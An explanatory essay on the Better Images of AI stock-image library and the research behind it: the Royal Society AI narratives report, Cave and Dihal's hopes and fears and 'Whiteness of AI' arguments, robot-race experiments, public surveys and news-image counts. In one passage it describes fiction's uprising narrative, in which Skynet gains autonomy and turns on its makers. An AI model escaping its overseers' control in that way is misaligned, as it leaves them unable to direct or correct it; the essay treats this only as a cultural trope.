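# Better Images of AI and the AI narratives research behind it

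## The AI Narratives project and the 2018 Royal Society report

Better Images of AI is a free online library of pictures of artificial intelligence (AI) and a campaign to get journalists, researchers and companies to use them. The non-profit organisation We and AI runs it with the BBC's research and development department, the University of Cambridge and other partners. The library opened in December 2021 with alternatives to the humanoid robots, glowing brains and streams of code that often accompany news about AI. Most of those illustrations are stock images, which *Better Images of AI*, a guide for users and creators (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), defines as images held in special databases for wide and generic use. An editor in a hurry searches such a database for "artificial intelligence" and uses an image from the first page of results.

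The reasoning behind the library comes largely from research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which Cambridge launched in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, directed the centre. Kanta Dihal, who had written a doctorate on how people explain quantum physics to adults and children, joined as a postdoctoral researcher. Sarah Dillon, a scholar of contemporary literature and film, led the centre's programme on narratives and justice. They worked with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, where Claire Craig was chief science policy officer.

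### From a public dialogue to four workshops

In 2016 and 2017 the Royal Society held the first British public dialogue on machine learning, in which computers learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. AI researchers met demographically representative groups of the public. Awareness of the technology was low, though awareness of its applications was somewhat higher. People judged each application separately, by its purpose, who would benefit and why it was needed. Questions from that dialogue, and from another project on data governance, led the Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) to start the AI Narratives project in 2017. CFI explained the motive by saying that AI and robotics "arrive pre-loaded with meaning", since people imagined intelligent machines long before anyone could build one.

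The project's main publication was the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which Craig, Cave, Dihal and Dillon wrote with three colleagues. They borrowed the literary theorist Mieke Bal's wide definition of narrative as an "ensemble of texts, images, spectacles, events and cultural artefacts" that tells a story. An AI narrative is then any portrayal, fictional or factual, of machines to which somebody ascribes intelligence. Novels, newspaper reports, advertisements and single pictures all count. This breadth is convenient, but it also makes it easy to apply a conclusion about films to stock images without a separate argument.

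The material came from four workshops in Cambridge and London, attended by more than 150 experts, including AI scientists, literary scholars, historians, anthropologists, journalists and policymakers. At the first, on 16 May 2017, participants discussed which stories about intelligent machines are most common and where they come from. At the second, on 30 May, scientists who had been closely involved in earlier public arguments about nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and climate change described how those arguments had gone. The third, held during CFI's annual conference in July 2017, covered myths about AI, the gap between how AI is portrayed and what it can do, and the influence of science fiction, the arts and the media. At the fourth, on 3 May 2018, the organisers presented their findings to professional communicators, including speakers from the BBC and *The Economist* and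 a graphic artist, and asked what might be done about them.

### Bodies, extremes and missing voices

People usually imagine intelligent machines with human bodies, and the team gave three reasons for this. First, Westerners, at least, tend to regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they start from a human when they picture another intelligent being, such as an angel or a machine. Second, storytellers give machines human jobs. In Homer's *Iliad*, which contains the oldest known story of something like AI, the smith-god Hephaestus makes golden maidens to work as servants, and in *Star Wars* C-3PO is a translator and diplomat. Third, film and television need bodies to show on screen, and viewers easily sympathise with the robots in the series *Westworld* because human actors play them.

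That need for something visible probably affects stock images most, since software gives a photographer very little to photograph. It doesn't apply to every story, however. In Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, benevolent, distributed Minds care for whole societies, and Robert Heinlein put an AI in a mainframe. The team treated such works as a notable sub-genre. When an AI has a human body, it usually also has a sex, often an exaggerated one, as with the muscular killer of the *Terminator* films or the beautiful Ava of *Ex Machina*.

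Popular portrayals of AI are also extreme. As a hopeful example, the team quoted Stephen Hawking and three fellow scientists, who wrote in 2014 that the end of war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list of what AI might bring. A great many other portrayals show robots rebelling, partly because a story about a perfect world in which nothing goes wrong is dull. To the workshop participants, whether a portrayal was hopeful or bleak seemed to depend on control. Gabriel Recchia's analysis of a collection of over 100,000 film subtitles, one of the few pieces of quantitative evidence at the workshops, found that control and its loss were a recurring motif in films about AI. Members of the public had raised the same concern in the machine-learning dialogue.

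The team's remaining complaint was that women and people of colour seldom write the best-known AI narratives or appear as their heroes, and that the stories often repeat stereotypes about them. The team also remarked that stock images of humanoid robots tend to show a man of white plastic with "visibly Caucasian" features, which fits an old racist association of whiteness with intellect. Cave and Dihal later developed this remark into a long argument about race. The team wrote that the Terminator is the image of choice for many British press outlets when they cover AI safety, and explained that publications short of advertising income and time turn to images that are familiar, sensational and readily available. In 2018 slides for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global AI Narratives*, Dihal admitted that the team "gets really tired of seeing pictures of the Terminator".

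### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal turned these eight hopes and fears into questions for a survey of the British public in *Scary Robots* (2019), where they also describe how each hope can go wrong.

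| Hope | Fear | How the hope turns into the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine gives people much longer lives | Inhumanity | In pursuing a longer life, a person loses their identity and becomes more machine than human |
| Ease: machines do the work nobody wants | Obsolescence | Freedom from work becomes loss of work |
| Gratification: machines supply pleasure and company | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to each other |
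| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising | The power turns on its owners |

The *Terminator* films show the mechanism at work in the last pair. A state wants to be safe from its enemies, so it builds Skynet, a computer network for defence. To be useful, Skynet must perceive threats and decide how to respond better than human officers can, so it needs intelligence and some freedom to act. Its makers have dominance as long as they can direct it. When it becomes self-aware, they lose control, and the same abilities that made it a good weapon make it dangerous to them. In *The automaton chronicles*, Cave and Dihal (2018) trace the trouble to a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". In a summary of a lecture at Cambridge, Dihal argues more generally that the qualities a machine would need to fulfil people's hopes also give it the autonomy to choose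 otherwise.

Control explains this pair very well. It fits gratification and alienation less well, because the machine may do exactly what its owner asks, and the harm comes from the owner liking it too much. People may lose control of their own lives in that case while still controlling the machine. The scheme is a useful classification. A reading of 300 works can establish that a theme recurs in them, but not how many people have absorbed it or what they believe as a result.

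Both the 300-work study and the workshops concern the English-speaking West. The team knew how much this left out, and their favourite counter-example was Japan, where the familiar robot is not the Terminator, as in Britain, but Doraemon, a podgy, friendly blue cat. An earlier Japanese example is Mighty Atom (Astro Boy in English), the hero of a manga series that began in 1952. Japanese fiction also usually gives AI a body, but presents it more often as a friend or tool than as a servant or slave. The comparison is only a sketch, but if it holds, giving a machine a body does not by itself make people afraid of it. Anyone who objects to pictures of robots therefore has to say whether they object to the robots having bodies or to their looking threatening.

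Dihal later directed the Global AI Narratives project, which was meant to collect stories from regions that the earlier work had left out. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives*, the foundation gave the project $229,960 for December 2018 to July 2021, and the plan included ten regional workshops and a scholarly collection. Cave and Dihal published an edited volume, *Imagining AI*, in 2023.

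### How stories might do harm

In the 2018 report, the team reasoned that most people know little about how AI works, so they base their expectations on the applications they have used and on common stories about the future. If these stories differ greatly from the technology, there could be several consequences.

Stories of utopia raise expectations that the technology cannot yet meet, and developers and communicators may add promises of their own. When the resulting hype bubble bursts, the public loses confidence in the technology and its champions. False fears about humanoid robots distract people from biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure, all of which are harder to turn into a gripping story. A debate about the future of work is similarly misdirected if everyone pictures a robot taking over a worker's job and nobody considers new kinds of business. Fear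 may also keep people from adopting something that would have helped them.

Stories about AI can influence policymakers directly or through the voters they answer to. A government misled by hope might leave the industry alone. The industry could then grow slowly for lack of support, or quickly in directions that society does not want. A government misled by fear might stifle the industry, or spend years regulating something that never needed it. The stories can also misdirect research money towards the fields they feature and away from others.

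These are sensible conjectures, and the team hedged them with "can" and "may" throughout. They are hard to test because they allow for both too much regulation and too little, and for both excessive confidence and its collapse, so almost any disappointing outcome could count in their favour. Whether a fear is "false" also depends on a forecast, and the team's belief in 2018 that much of what the stories depict was decades if not centuries away now looks mistaken.

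For support they looked to the three older controversies. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1954 that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter", and critics were still quoting the line decades later. Susannah Odell, a policy adviser, argued in the Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017), published between the third and fourth workshops, that early optimism sets unintended milestones and the public may judge a technology by its failure to reach them. Nuclear power is also the only case in which a picture, the mushroom cloud, plays a large part. But photographs of the mushroom cloud showed real explosions, and Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima were real accidents, so it is difficult to say how much of the public's later wariness came from stories and how much from accidents. Some participants thought that fear had done good by making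 nuclear engineers build safety into their working habits.

Supporters of GM crops talked of feeding the world, for example with rice enriched with vitamin A, while opponents asked who owned the seeds. The crops became a focus for wider worries about globalisation, corporate power and the legacy of colonialism. The team inferred that such worries can distract from a technology's actual risks and benefits, and that how people receive a technology depends on who they think will profit. This reading is persuasive, but it fits poorly with a campaign about images. If people distrusted GM crops because they distrusted the companies selling them, more accurate pictures of maize would have changed little, and the team pointed out that a few corporations play a similar role in AI.

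Climate scientists use terms such as "low confidence" and "uncertainty" in a technical sense that other people understand quite differently, and trust in the speaker affects how listeners interpret them. People can also feel that climate change has nothing to do with them because its time-scale is distant. The team concluded from this that communicators should be plain about what is known, what is not, and over what period.

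The team wanted to add to the existing narratives by drawing in a wider range of authors, holding more public dialogues and being more open about uncertainty. They wrote that attempts to control public narratives are "neither achievable nor desirable". One of their questions for practitioners was what images might make a compelling alternative to the humanoid. Workshop participants suggested the distributed intelligence of bees and ants, the collective intelligence of a business, and the everyday settings in which people already use AI.

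### The case for changing the images

Better Images of AI took up that question, and in doing so completed an argument that has four steps:

1. A few kinds of image dominate.
2. People form ideas of AI from them.
3. Those ideas do harm.
4. Different images would reduce the harm.

The 2018 report makes the first three claims, but about AI narratives in general, and most of its examples come from films and novels. On the fourth, it offers suggestions and a question. The image project narrowed the claims to stock images and answered yes to the question. In UKRI's public record of the project's research grant, *Better Images of AI*, the researchers say the usual pictures "threaten to distort the public understanding of new technologies", and state the aim of finding or making images that "accurately shape public perceptions". Dihal and Duarte go further. They write, without giving a reference,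 that stock images "strongly influence" how non-experts think about a topic. They also write that the project's images and advice help to reduce damaging misconceptions.

The narrowing needs its own evidence. A *Terminator* film has a plot and holds its audience's attention for most of two hours, whereas a reader may glance at a stock image for a second before starting an article that contradicts it. The glance may matter because it recalls the film, or because the reader sees the same picture every week. Both explanations are plausible, but the workshops did not establish either.

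Expert workshops are good at suggesting possible causes, and historical analogies are good at showing that a similar cause has operated before, but neither measures the size of an effect. The workshops may also have confirmed what the team already believed. It had set up the project because it saw a gap between stories and science, a prevalence of fear and a lack of diversity, and it reported much the same list as findings. The team stated that its write-up was not a systematic review and listed the research still to do, including studies of a decade of media coverage to establish how common the recurring tropes and images are. It made its remark about the Terminator in the British press before any such count. The team cited a House of Lords committee for the claim that people take their expectations from prevalent narratives. Neither the workshops nor the reading of 300 works tested this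 by showing two groups different pictures of AI and asking what they then expected of the technology.

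## The argument of "The Whiteness of AI"

*The Whiteness of AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2020) devotes nineteen pages to the white plastic robots of stock images, a subject the 2018 report covered in a few lines. It argues that people in the English-speaking West mostly picture intelligent machines as White, that habit alone does not explain this, and that picturing them this way may do harm. If the argument is right, the campaign for better images can point to a more definite harm than hype or misplaced fear.

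Cave and Dihal write "White" for the ethnicity and "white" for the colour. Much of the dispute is about whether a white plastic robot is also White. Racialising a machine means giving it traits that people use to tell races apart, such as skin colour, facial features, accent, manners or a supposed quality like diligence. The sociologist Joe Feagin uses "white racial frame" for the stereotypes, stories, images and feelings that sustain a racial hierarchy with White people at the top. White people rarely notice the frame because they think of race as something only other people have.

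The method is close to literary criticism. Cave and Dihal call it qualitative, and they quote de la Peña, a scholar of technology and race, who says that studying Whiteness means working with "evidence more interpretive than tangible". That is a reasonable way to read a film, but the argument also has premises that researchers can check with experiments and counts, and some of those premises are weaker than Cave and Dihal suggest.

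### Whether people see race in a robot

In *Robots and racism* (2018), Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues recoloured photographs of Nao, a small humanoid robot, to match the skin of Black and White people. They asked participants to pick the robot's race from a list that included "does not apply". Across the experiments, 53 to 70% picked the intended race, and 7 to 20% picked "does not apply".

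Participants had been playing a police officer who shoots armed suspects, which might have made them think about race, so the team also asked people who had not played the game. The Next Web (2018) reported that only 11.3% of that group chose "does not apply" for the black robot and 7.5% for the white one. The game therefore doesn't explain the answers, but the question itself might, because anyone who sees a skin-toned robot beside a list of races can guess what the researcher is after. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who worked on the study, later wrote in *Do robots have race?* that people will identify a robot's race "when asked".

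The shooting game avoids this problem because it measures reactions rather than opinions. A figure appears for less than a second, holding either a gun or something harmless, and the participant must shoot or hold fire. When Correll and colleagues introduced the game in 2002, people shot armed Black men faster than armed White men, and held fire faster for unarmed White men than for unarmed Black men. Psychologists call this "shooter bias". Bartneck and colleagues mixed pictures of people with pictures of recoloured Nao robots and found shooter bias against the black ones too.

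Cave and Dihal cite a second study as having found the same thing, but the sentence they quote from it summarises the first. *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White* (Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2019) reported more mixed results. In one experiment, the researchers showed 106 people only robots and asked nothing about race until afterwards. Participants took 5 to 8 milliseconds longer to hold fire when an unarmed robot was black, but shot armed robots of both colours equally fast. In the other experiment, whose result Cave and Dihal leave out, the researchers tested 312 people and added a brown robot. The overall bias was no longer statistically significant and persisted for only one of three robot models, so the effect may depend on having exactly two groups to sort.

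Cave and Dihal also rely on *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* (Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues, 2018), a study of YouTube comments on three lifelike female androids. Assistants who did not know the hypothesis marked a comment as dehumanising if it was sexualising, racist or abusive. They marked 42% of the comments on Bina48, which looks Black, 36% on Yangyang, which looks Asian, and 18% on Nadine, which looks White. Cave and Dihal write that Bina48 and Yangyang each received over twice as many such comments as Nadine, but Yangyang's rate was 1.93 times Nadine's. A larger problem is that the study used only one video per robot, so other differences between the robots or the videos could have contributed. Racist remarks also counted towards the total, and a White robot is unlikely to attract many.

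Later work has not settled the matter. In *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, He, Zhang and Barfield (2025) asked 421 Americans to choose robots for four workplaces from a line-up of four skin tones, silver and teal. For the hospital, 28% chose the lightest skin tone and 4% the darkest. For the construction site, 9% chose the lightest and 19% the darkest. These choices fit stereotypes about who does which job and are the best experimental support for Cave and Dihal's link between Whiteness and professional work. But roughly half the choices were silver or teal, and Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* reports that many participants explained their choices in terms of dirt, saying that a light robot looks clean in a hospital and a dark one hides mud on a construction site. The robot's shape, which ranged from a limbless machine to a full human figure, made no significant difference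 in the statistical models. That does not fit the view that people start to see race in robots as the machines become more human.

Other researchers have looked for racial stereotyping of robots and found little. *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?* (Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard, 2018) found that a robot's skin colour had no significant effect on how 198 people read its emotions when the researchers avoided reminding them of stereotypes. *A Kind Apart* (Banks and Koban, 2022) found that skin tone and sex had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped a humanoid robot, which they seemed to stereotype as a robot. On balance, people can assign a race to a skin-toned robot when a researcher invites them to, and in some settings they act on it.

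### Four areas and two searches

Cave and Dihal then argue that the race people give to intelligent machines is usually White, and look for evidence in four areas. The first is humanoid robots, where they cite roboticists on the prevalence of white casings and discuss Sophia, a talking robot with a White woman's face, which Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017. They also quote Riek and Howard's statement that the vast majority of androids have "Asian or Caucasian" features. This is evidence that Black robots are rare, but not that White ones predominate.

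Voice assistants have no skin, so the evidence comes from how they speak. A former Apple employee recalled asking about African American English while the team worked on English dialects for Siri. The boss answered that Apple products were for "the premium market". This is one anecdote, but unlike most of the other examples, it shows someone making the choice knowingly.

White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop, the artificial "replicants" of *Blade Runner* and Ava in *Ex Machina*, and voice the bodiless HAL 9000 in *2001* and Samantha in *Her*. Cave and Dihal name *Westworld* and *Humans* as recent series with more varied androids.

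For stock images, the area that matters most to the library, Cave and Dihal ran two Google image searches on 13 April 2020, using the anonymous Tor browser so that their location and search history would not affect the results. They reasoned that the top results reach a very large audience and that Google favours what influential sites already use, so the results both spread a picture and indicate how common it is.

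The search for "artificial intelligence" gave 17 pictures. Many showed only brains or circuits, which Cave and Dihal set aside as too abstract to have a race. Two showed human hands, both White, and two showed humanoid robots, both white. Cave and Dihal concluded that "inasmuch as the machines are racialised, they are racialised as White". The search for "artificial intelligence robot" gave 18 pictures, and an even larger share of them showed machines "white in colour or racialised as White or both".

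Two searches on one day can't establish prevalence, and the conclusion from the first rests on four pictures. Judging by that search, the typical picture of AI has no body. The second search included the word "robot", so it gives evidence about the colour of pictured robots, but not about how often robots are used to represent AI. Its result also combines white as a colour with White as a race, which "The Whiteness of AI" carefully distinguishes. Cave and Dihal gave no rules for classifying a picture, and systematic counts of news images are a better guide. The University of Cambridge press release omitted their caution and stated that all the non-abstract results were Caucasian or literally white.

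A hostile review in Quillette, *The White of the AI*, counts 39 images in the whole paper and calls that embarrassingly meagre. The reviewer sees a blackish face and two bluish ones in the first set of results, which Cave and Dihal don't mention, and finds fewer than ten different robots in the second set. The repetition is less damaging than it sounds, because a reader who sees the same white robot in three articles has still seen a white robot three times. It matters more for explaining why the robots are white, because three images of one robot reflect only one designer's decision. Some of the review is careless. The reviewer complains that the paper leaves out *Westworld* and the robot Pepper, but Cave and Dihal name both.

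### White plastic

The step from skin-toned robots to stock images is the weakest in the argument. The "white" robot in the shooting game was pinkish and the "black" one deep brown, as CNN (2019) noted, whereas the typical stock robot is literally white. To connect the two, Cave and Dihal cite a remark by Bartneck and colleagues that the main research robots have white casings and "are presumably White". The experiments did not test this presumption. Addison and colleagues suggested robots in true black and true white as one possibility that future studies might try.

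In Barfield's study, *Discrimination and Stereotypical Responses to Robots as a Function of Robot Colorization*, 175 participants thought that society would discriminate more against a black or rainbow-coloured robot than against a white one. So people do attach social meaning to a robot's colour, but that meaning need not be racial, since the result also held for the rainbow-coloured robot. The participants were also predicting how other people would behave.

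White may also just be a default in product design. The Quillette reviewer points out that plastic is naturally white and that white stands out against the blue backgrounds illustrators like. Bartneck, whose experiments started much of this research, told Scientific American, "Nobody cares about the color of your washing machine." In the same article, Sparrow suggested that engineers copy the sleek future in the science fiction they grew up with, whose authors imagined it as White.

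These explanations don't exclude race. Cave and Dihal, following the film scholar Richard Dyer, trace a long association of Whiteness with cleanliness and purity, so a manufacturer who picks white because it looks clean may be drawing on that history without knowing it. But this argument needs evidence that viewers pick up the racial meaning as well as the cleanliness. The shape of the face would be better evidence than the colour of the plastic. Cave and Dihal say that robots look more Caucasian as they become more realistic, but they didn't measure any faces.

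### Three explanations

Cave and Dihal's first explanation is that White creators reproduce themselves. Where Whiteness is the unnoticed norm, a designer trying to make a machine look human will make it look White without thinking about it. They accept this as part of the answer, but argue that it can't be the whole answer because White science-fiction writers don't always make their aliens White. Ming the Merciless, the emperor of the planet Mongo in the *Flash Gordon* comics, is an East Asian caricature, and critics have seen a West Indian caricature in Jar Jar Binks of *Star Wars*. The race of an imagined being is therefore a choice, and the choice to make AI White needs its own explanation.

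The aliens show that writers can override the White default, but not that they make AI White more often than aliens. White actors play both Superman and Mr Spock, who are aliens. To establish a difference, someone would have to count how often AI, aliens and ordinary human characters are White. The count should include human characters because a film industry that casts mostly White actors will produce mostly White androids, whatever filmmakers think about AI.

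The second explanation is that people associate the qualities of AI with White people. Colonisers justified their rule by claiming superior intelligence, particularly the ability to think in universal terms, and described other peoples as limited by their bodies and cultures. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" names the quality they had reserved for themselves. Much talk of AI also concerns law, medicine and other professions that long excluded people of colour. Cave and Dihal think White audiences can't imagine being overtaken by people they have ranked below themselves, so in stories where machines rise up and surpass their makers, the machines are exaggerated versions of White men and women, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator. Even *Blade Runner*, which borrows from stories of slave revolt, has White rebels.

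The third explanation, offered as a hypothesis, concerns servants. AI is supposed to give its owners a life of ease. Wealthy households now rely heavily for that ease on working-class women of colour, whom employers have often preferred not to notice. A White machine servant would do the work without them, leaving an imagined utopia with no people of colour in it. The literary scholar Jennifer Rhee had already observed that advertisements for household robots show White families at leisure and leave out the women who do this work now.

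The last two explanations are in tension. In one, a machine is White because it is superior, and in the other because it is a servant whose White owners want no contact with other races. Together they cover masters, conquerors, professionals and maids, so it is hard to think of a White machine that would count against the theory. Household advertising could also be explained more simply by companies targeting the customers they expect to have.

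### The predicted harms

Cave and Dihal expect harm of three kinds:

- **Prejudice amplified.** Pictures that always give intelligence a White body pass on the association they came from. They could influence who wants to work in AI and whom employers think suitable, and a mostly White workforce would go on to make similar products and pictures.
- **People of colour ranked below machines.** White machines take a place in the racial hierarchy above groups who already suffer discrimination. People tend to favour the suggestions of automated systems over those of other people, and the effect may be stronger when the system seems White and the person is not.
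- **Risks misjudged.** Public debate could concentrate on what AI will do to White middle-class professionals, and neglect marginalised groups whom it is likely to hurt more.

Cave and Dihal write "We might speculate" only in their point about automated suggestions. They hedge the others with "can" or "could", and write that all their interpretations and implications need further investigation. Dihal was firmer in the press release, saying that people of colour will find it harder to build careers in AI because it seems White. None of the experiments on robots and race tested this claim. The third harm also has plenty of other possible causes. For example, professionals write most of the commentary on automation and naturally worry about their own jobs.

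### Gender, variety and the diversity dilemma

The philosopher Shelley Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, agreed that AI is predominantly White but thought an analysis based on race alone was too coarse. Many real products resemble idealised daughters, wives and secretaries rather than their male designers. Siri and Alexa sound soft and patient, and Sophia wears lipstick. By contrast, of the 18 robots in the stock images from Cave and Dihal's second search, Park counted 14 with square jaws, heavy brows and broad shoulders. None smiled, and several posed like Rodin's *Thinker*. Companies sell sociable, feminine machines, while editors illustrate AI with a solitary masculine figure deep in thought. For anyone choosing pictures, this specific mismatch between image and product is a more useful observation than the colour of the casing.

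Park also pointed out that White machines appear in many roles, not all of them clever. Some are innocent children, and Odi in *Humans* is old and failing. A more diverse cast doesn't solve the problem either. James Earl Jones, a Black actor, voices Darth Vader, and casting a Mexican actor as Bender, the drinking, gambling robot in *Futurama*, would not change the stereotype.

Cave and Dihal illustrated their paper with a still of Vikander's Ava from *Ex Machina*, which shows little of how the film handles race. Whatever the faults in its treatment of race, the film does not simply leave people of colour out. Oscar Isaac, who has Guatemalan and Cuban parents, plays the inventor, and Sonoya Mizuno plays Kyoko, the android servant who helps to kill him. An earlier android, played by the Mongolian-born Gana Bayarsaikhan, demands her freedom and smashes her arms to pieces against the glass. At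 the end, Ava walks out wearing skin taken from an Asian android, while the White programmer who fell for her stays locked inside.

Cave and Dihal (2021), in *Race and AI*, answered Park that portrayals can be varied without being diverse. White characters may be geniuses, thugs or children, because the frame presents White people as individuals who can be anything, while characters of colour get a few stereotyped roles. On this view, the only counter-example would be a powerful, intelligent machine of another race, rather than a stupid or wicked White robot. They read *Ex Machina* as ranking its androids by race. Ava is eloquent and passes for human, Kyoko is mute and serves, and the Black android Jasmine has no head. The reading is persuasive for those three, but it leaves out the android played by Bayarsaikhan, who can speak and rebels.

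The reply improves the theory by turning a loose claim about Whiteness into one that could be tested by recording the race and role of each AI character. It also leaves much to interpretation. Park sees Schwarzenegger's muscles in *The Terminator* as a sign of dark savagery, while Cave and Dihal see them as a sign of the White mind's conquest of the body, and nothing in the film settles which reading is right.

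Changing the pictures is harder than it looks, for a reason they take from Sparrow's *Robotics has a race problem* (2020). White robots reinforce the link between Whiteness and intelligence, but most robots are servants, and a Black or brown servant machine would revive an older racist association. Cave and Dihal suggest three ways out:

1. Designers can avoid race, or human form altogether. This may cost something, since people often trust human-like machines more, and one study found that users, especially Black users, felt closer to a chatbot whose avatar shared their race.
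2. Writers can make the stereotype their subject, as *Westworld* does when Maeve, an android brothel madam played by Thandiwe Newton, leads a revolt.
3. Film-makers can give the powerful roles to actors of colour, as in *Outside the Wire*, where Anthony Mackie plays a morally complex android soldier.

Better Images of AI advises against white robots. The choices that He and colleagues recorded give this advice some support, since many people chose silver or teal when they could. Avoiding human form is the easiest remedy for a stock image, which has no plot in which to criticise a stereotype. Cave and Dihal thought that changing the robot's race would be only a superficial fix. They wanted portrayals of the resources, labour and data behind AI, and gave as an example *Sleep Dealer*, a 2008 film in which Mexican workers operate robots in the United States from across the border, out of sight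 of the people they serve.

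## What surveys, image counts and experiments show

Workshops and readings of films can suggest that pictures of robots mislead people about AI. To check this, researchers need to know what people believe about AI, which pictures accompany the news, and whether a different picture would change anyone's mind. They know a fair amount about the beliefs, less about the pictures in the news, and very little about the pictures' effect.

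### What people believe about AI

*Scary Robots* reports a survey by Cave and colleagues of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the United Kingdom, using an online panel that the market research company GfK ran for the BBC. The results predate ChatGPT by more than three years, so they are best read as history. Of those surveyed, 85% had heard of AI, and 622 described it as they would to a friend. The researchers counted 42% of the descriptions as plausible because they involved computers doing something like learning or making decisions. The better-known figure is 25%, which the abstract gives as the share who "thought it meant robots". However, the researchers counted descriptions that mentioned robots, and some people may have offered a robot only as an example.

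The researchers then gave everyone who had heard of AI a definition and showed them one sentence for each of the eight hopes and fears. People said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, and rated their feelings about it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited. It counts the top three points of a similar scale as "likely".

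| Narrative | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |

Only ease and immortality raised more excitement than concern. The other two "hopes", dominance and gratification, concerned more people than they excited. The single scale hides mixed feelings, because anyone both excited and concerned had to choose a number in the middle. The researchers meant obsolescence to be about jobs and alienation to be about relationships, but they acknowledged that their obsolescence sentence described machines replacing people "in jobs, relationships and socialising". The 51%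 for obsolescence may therefore include people worried about loneliness.

The main gap in the evidence about images is that respondents weren't asked which pictures of AI they had seen. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when describing AI, and just two of them named *The Terminator*, but this isn't strong evidence against an influence because respondents weren't asked where their ideas came from. A better clue in the table is that 51% worried about alienation and only 20% had heard of it, so at least three in five of the worried people were reacting to an idea they didn't remember meeting before. People can evidently find a story about AI disturbing the first time they hear it, so widespread concern doesn't show that years of robot pictures caused it.

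The survey also found that 61.8% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops, whichever narrative they had heard. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Respondents blamed their age, big companies, distant politicians or their own lack of expertise, which better images would do little to change.

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about a thousand Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like...". The survey ran from May 2023 to August 2024, with some gaps. After removing answers that looked machine-written, they had nearly 12,000 metaphors, which they sorted into 20 groups using clustering software and their own judgement. Tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives made up 10% of the metaphors, brains 10%, search engines 9%, assistants 8%, robots 8% and thieves only 0.5%.

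Robots and brains, two of the most common clichés in stock images, make up nearly a fifth of the metaphors, though most people chose something else. The robot group grew during the study. But the researchers did not ask about pictures, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" would make many people think of a brain even if they had never seen a stock image of one.

Cheng and colleagues also report that the metaphors became 34% more human-like over the period. They measured this by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". By this test, "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because teachers are people. Someone may choose that comparison because a chatbot explains things well, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean growing confusion. The rise coincided with the spread of chatbots, which is at least as good an explanation as any change in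 illustrations.

More recent surveys suggest that people's experience of using AI has replaced some of their older associations with it. In an undated earlier poll, YouGov gave Americans ten technologies and asked which came to mind first when they thought of AI. Robotic automation systems led with 20%, ahead of text generators with 13%, and people over 45 were the most likely to think of robotics. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, chatbots were the most common first association, and only about one in ten people named robots and science fiction. The answers aren't strictly comparable, partly because a "robotic automation system" could be an arm in a car factory. Still, at least in the United States, a campaign against the idea that AI means robots is now aimed at a minority view.

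Britons have not become more positive about AI as they have become more familiar with it. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons said in 2026 that products using AI made them nervous, against an average of 50% across 32 countries. Only 29% were excited, eight percentage points fewer than in 2025. In the third wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* survey, people reported understanding AI better than before, but a growing share expected it to harm society, and "scary" was still a common description. The 2018 Royal Society report had attributed much fear of AI to ignorance and misleading stories. If those were the main causes, fear should have fallen as people got to know the technology. These are national trends, and many other things changed in the same years, but they don't support the hope that a more accurate picture of AI will be more reassuring.

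### Which pictures the news uses

The most detailed count of news images comes from Germany. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025), Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues collected articles from six national newspapers and magazines, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Der Spiegel*, that had "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline or subtitle. They found 589 illustrated articles, with 818 images, from 2019 and the year starting in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Three trained coders recorded the objects in each image and could list several per image.

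People were the most common object in both periods, making up 44% of all objects in 2019 and 45% in the later year. Robots fell from 16% to 7% of objects, while computers rose from 9% to 13%. These figures don't directly give the share of images that showed a robot. The coders found 67 robots in the later year's 668 images, so at most about 10% of those images showed one, compared with at most about 23% in 2019.

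Most of the people in the images were the protagonists of the articles, often scientists or managers, and their portraits were not meant to show AI. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks against the campaign's first claim, that a few kinds of image dominate. Objects meant to represent AI directly made up 37% of the total in 2019 and 23% later. If all the robots belong in that group, they were about 43% of it in 2019 and 30% later. Nearly all the later robots, 97%, were humanoid. So editors usually used a person when they had one to photograph, but still chose a humanoid robot fairly often when they had to picture the technology itself.

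An earlier count, which Kong presented at a conference in 2019, fits this reading. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, Kong found people in 72% of the *New York Times*'s images of AI and 85% of *China Daily*'s. Images that showed AI itself typically depicted it as a humanoid robot.

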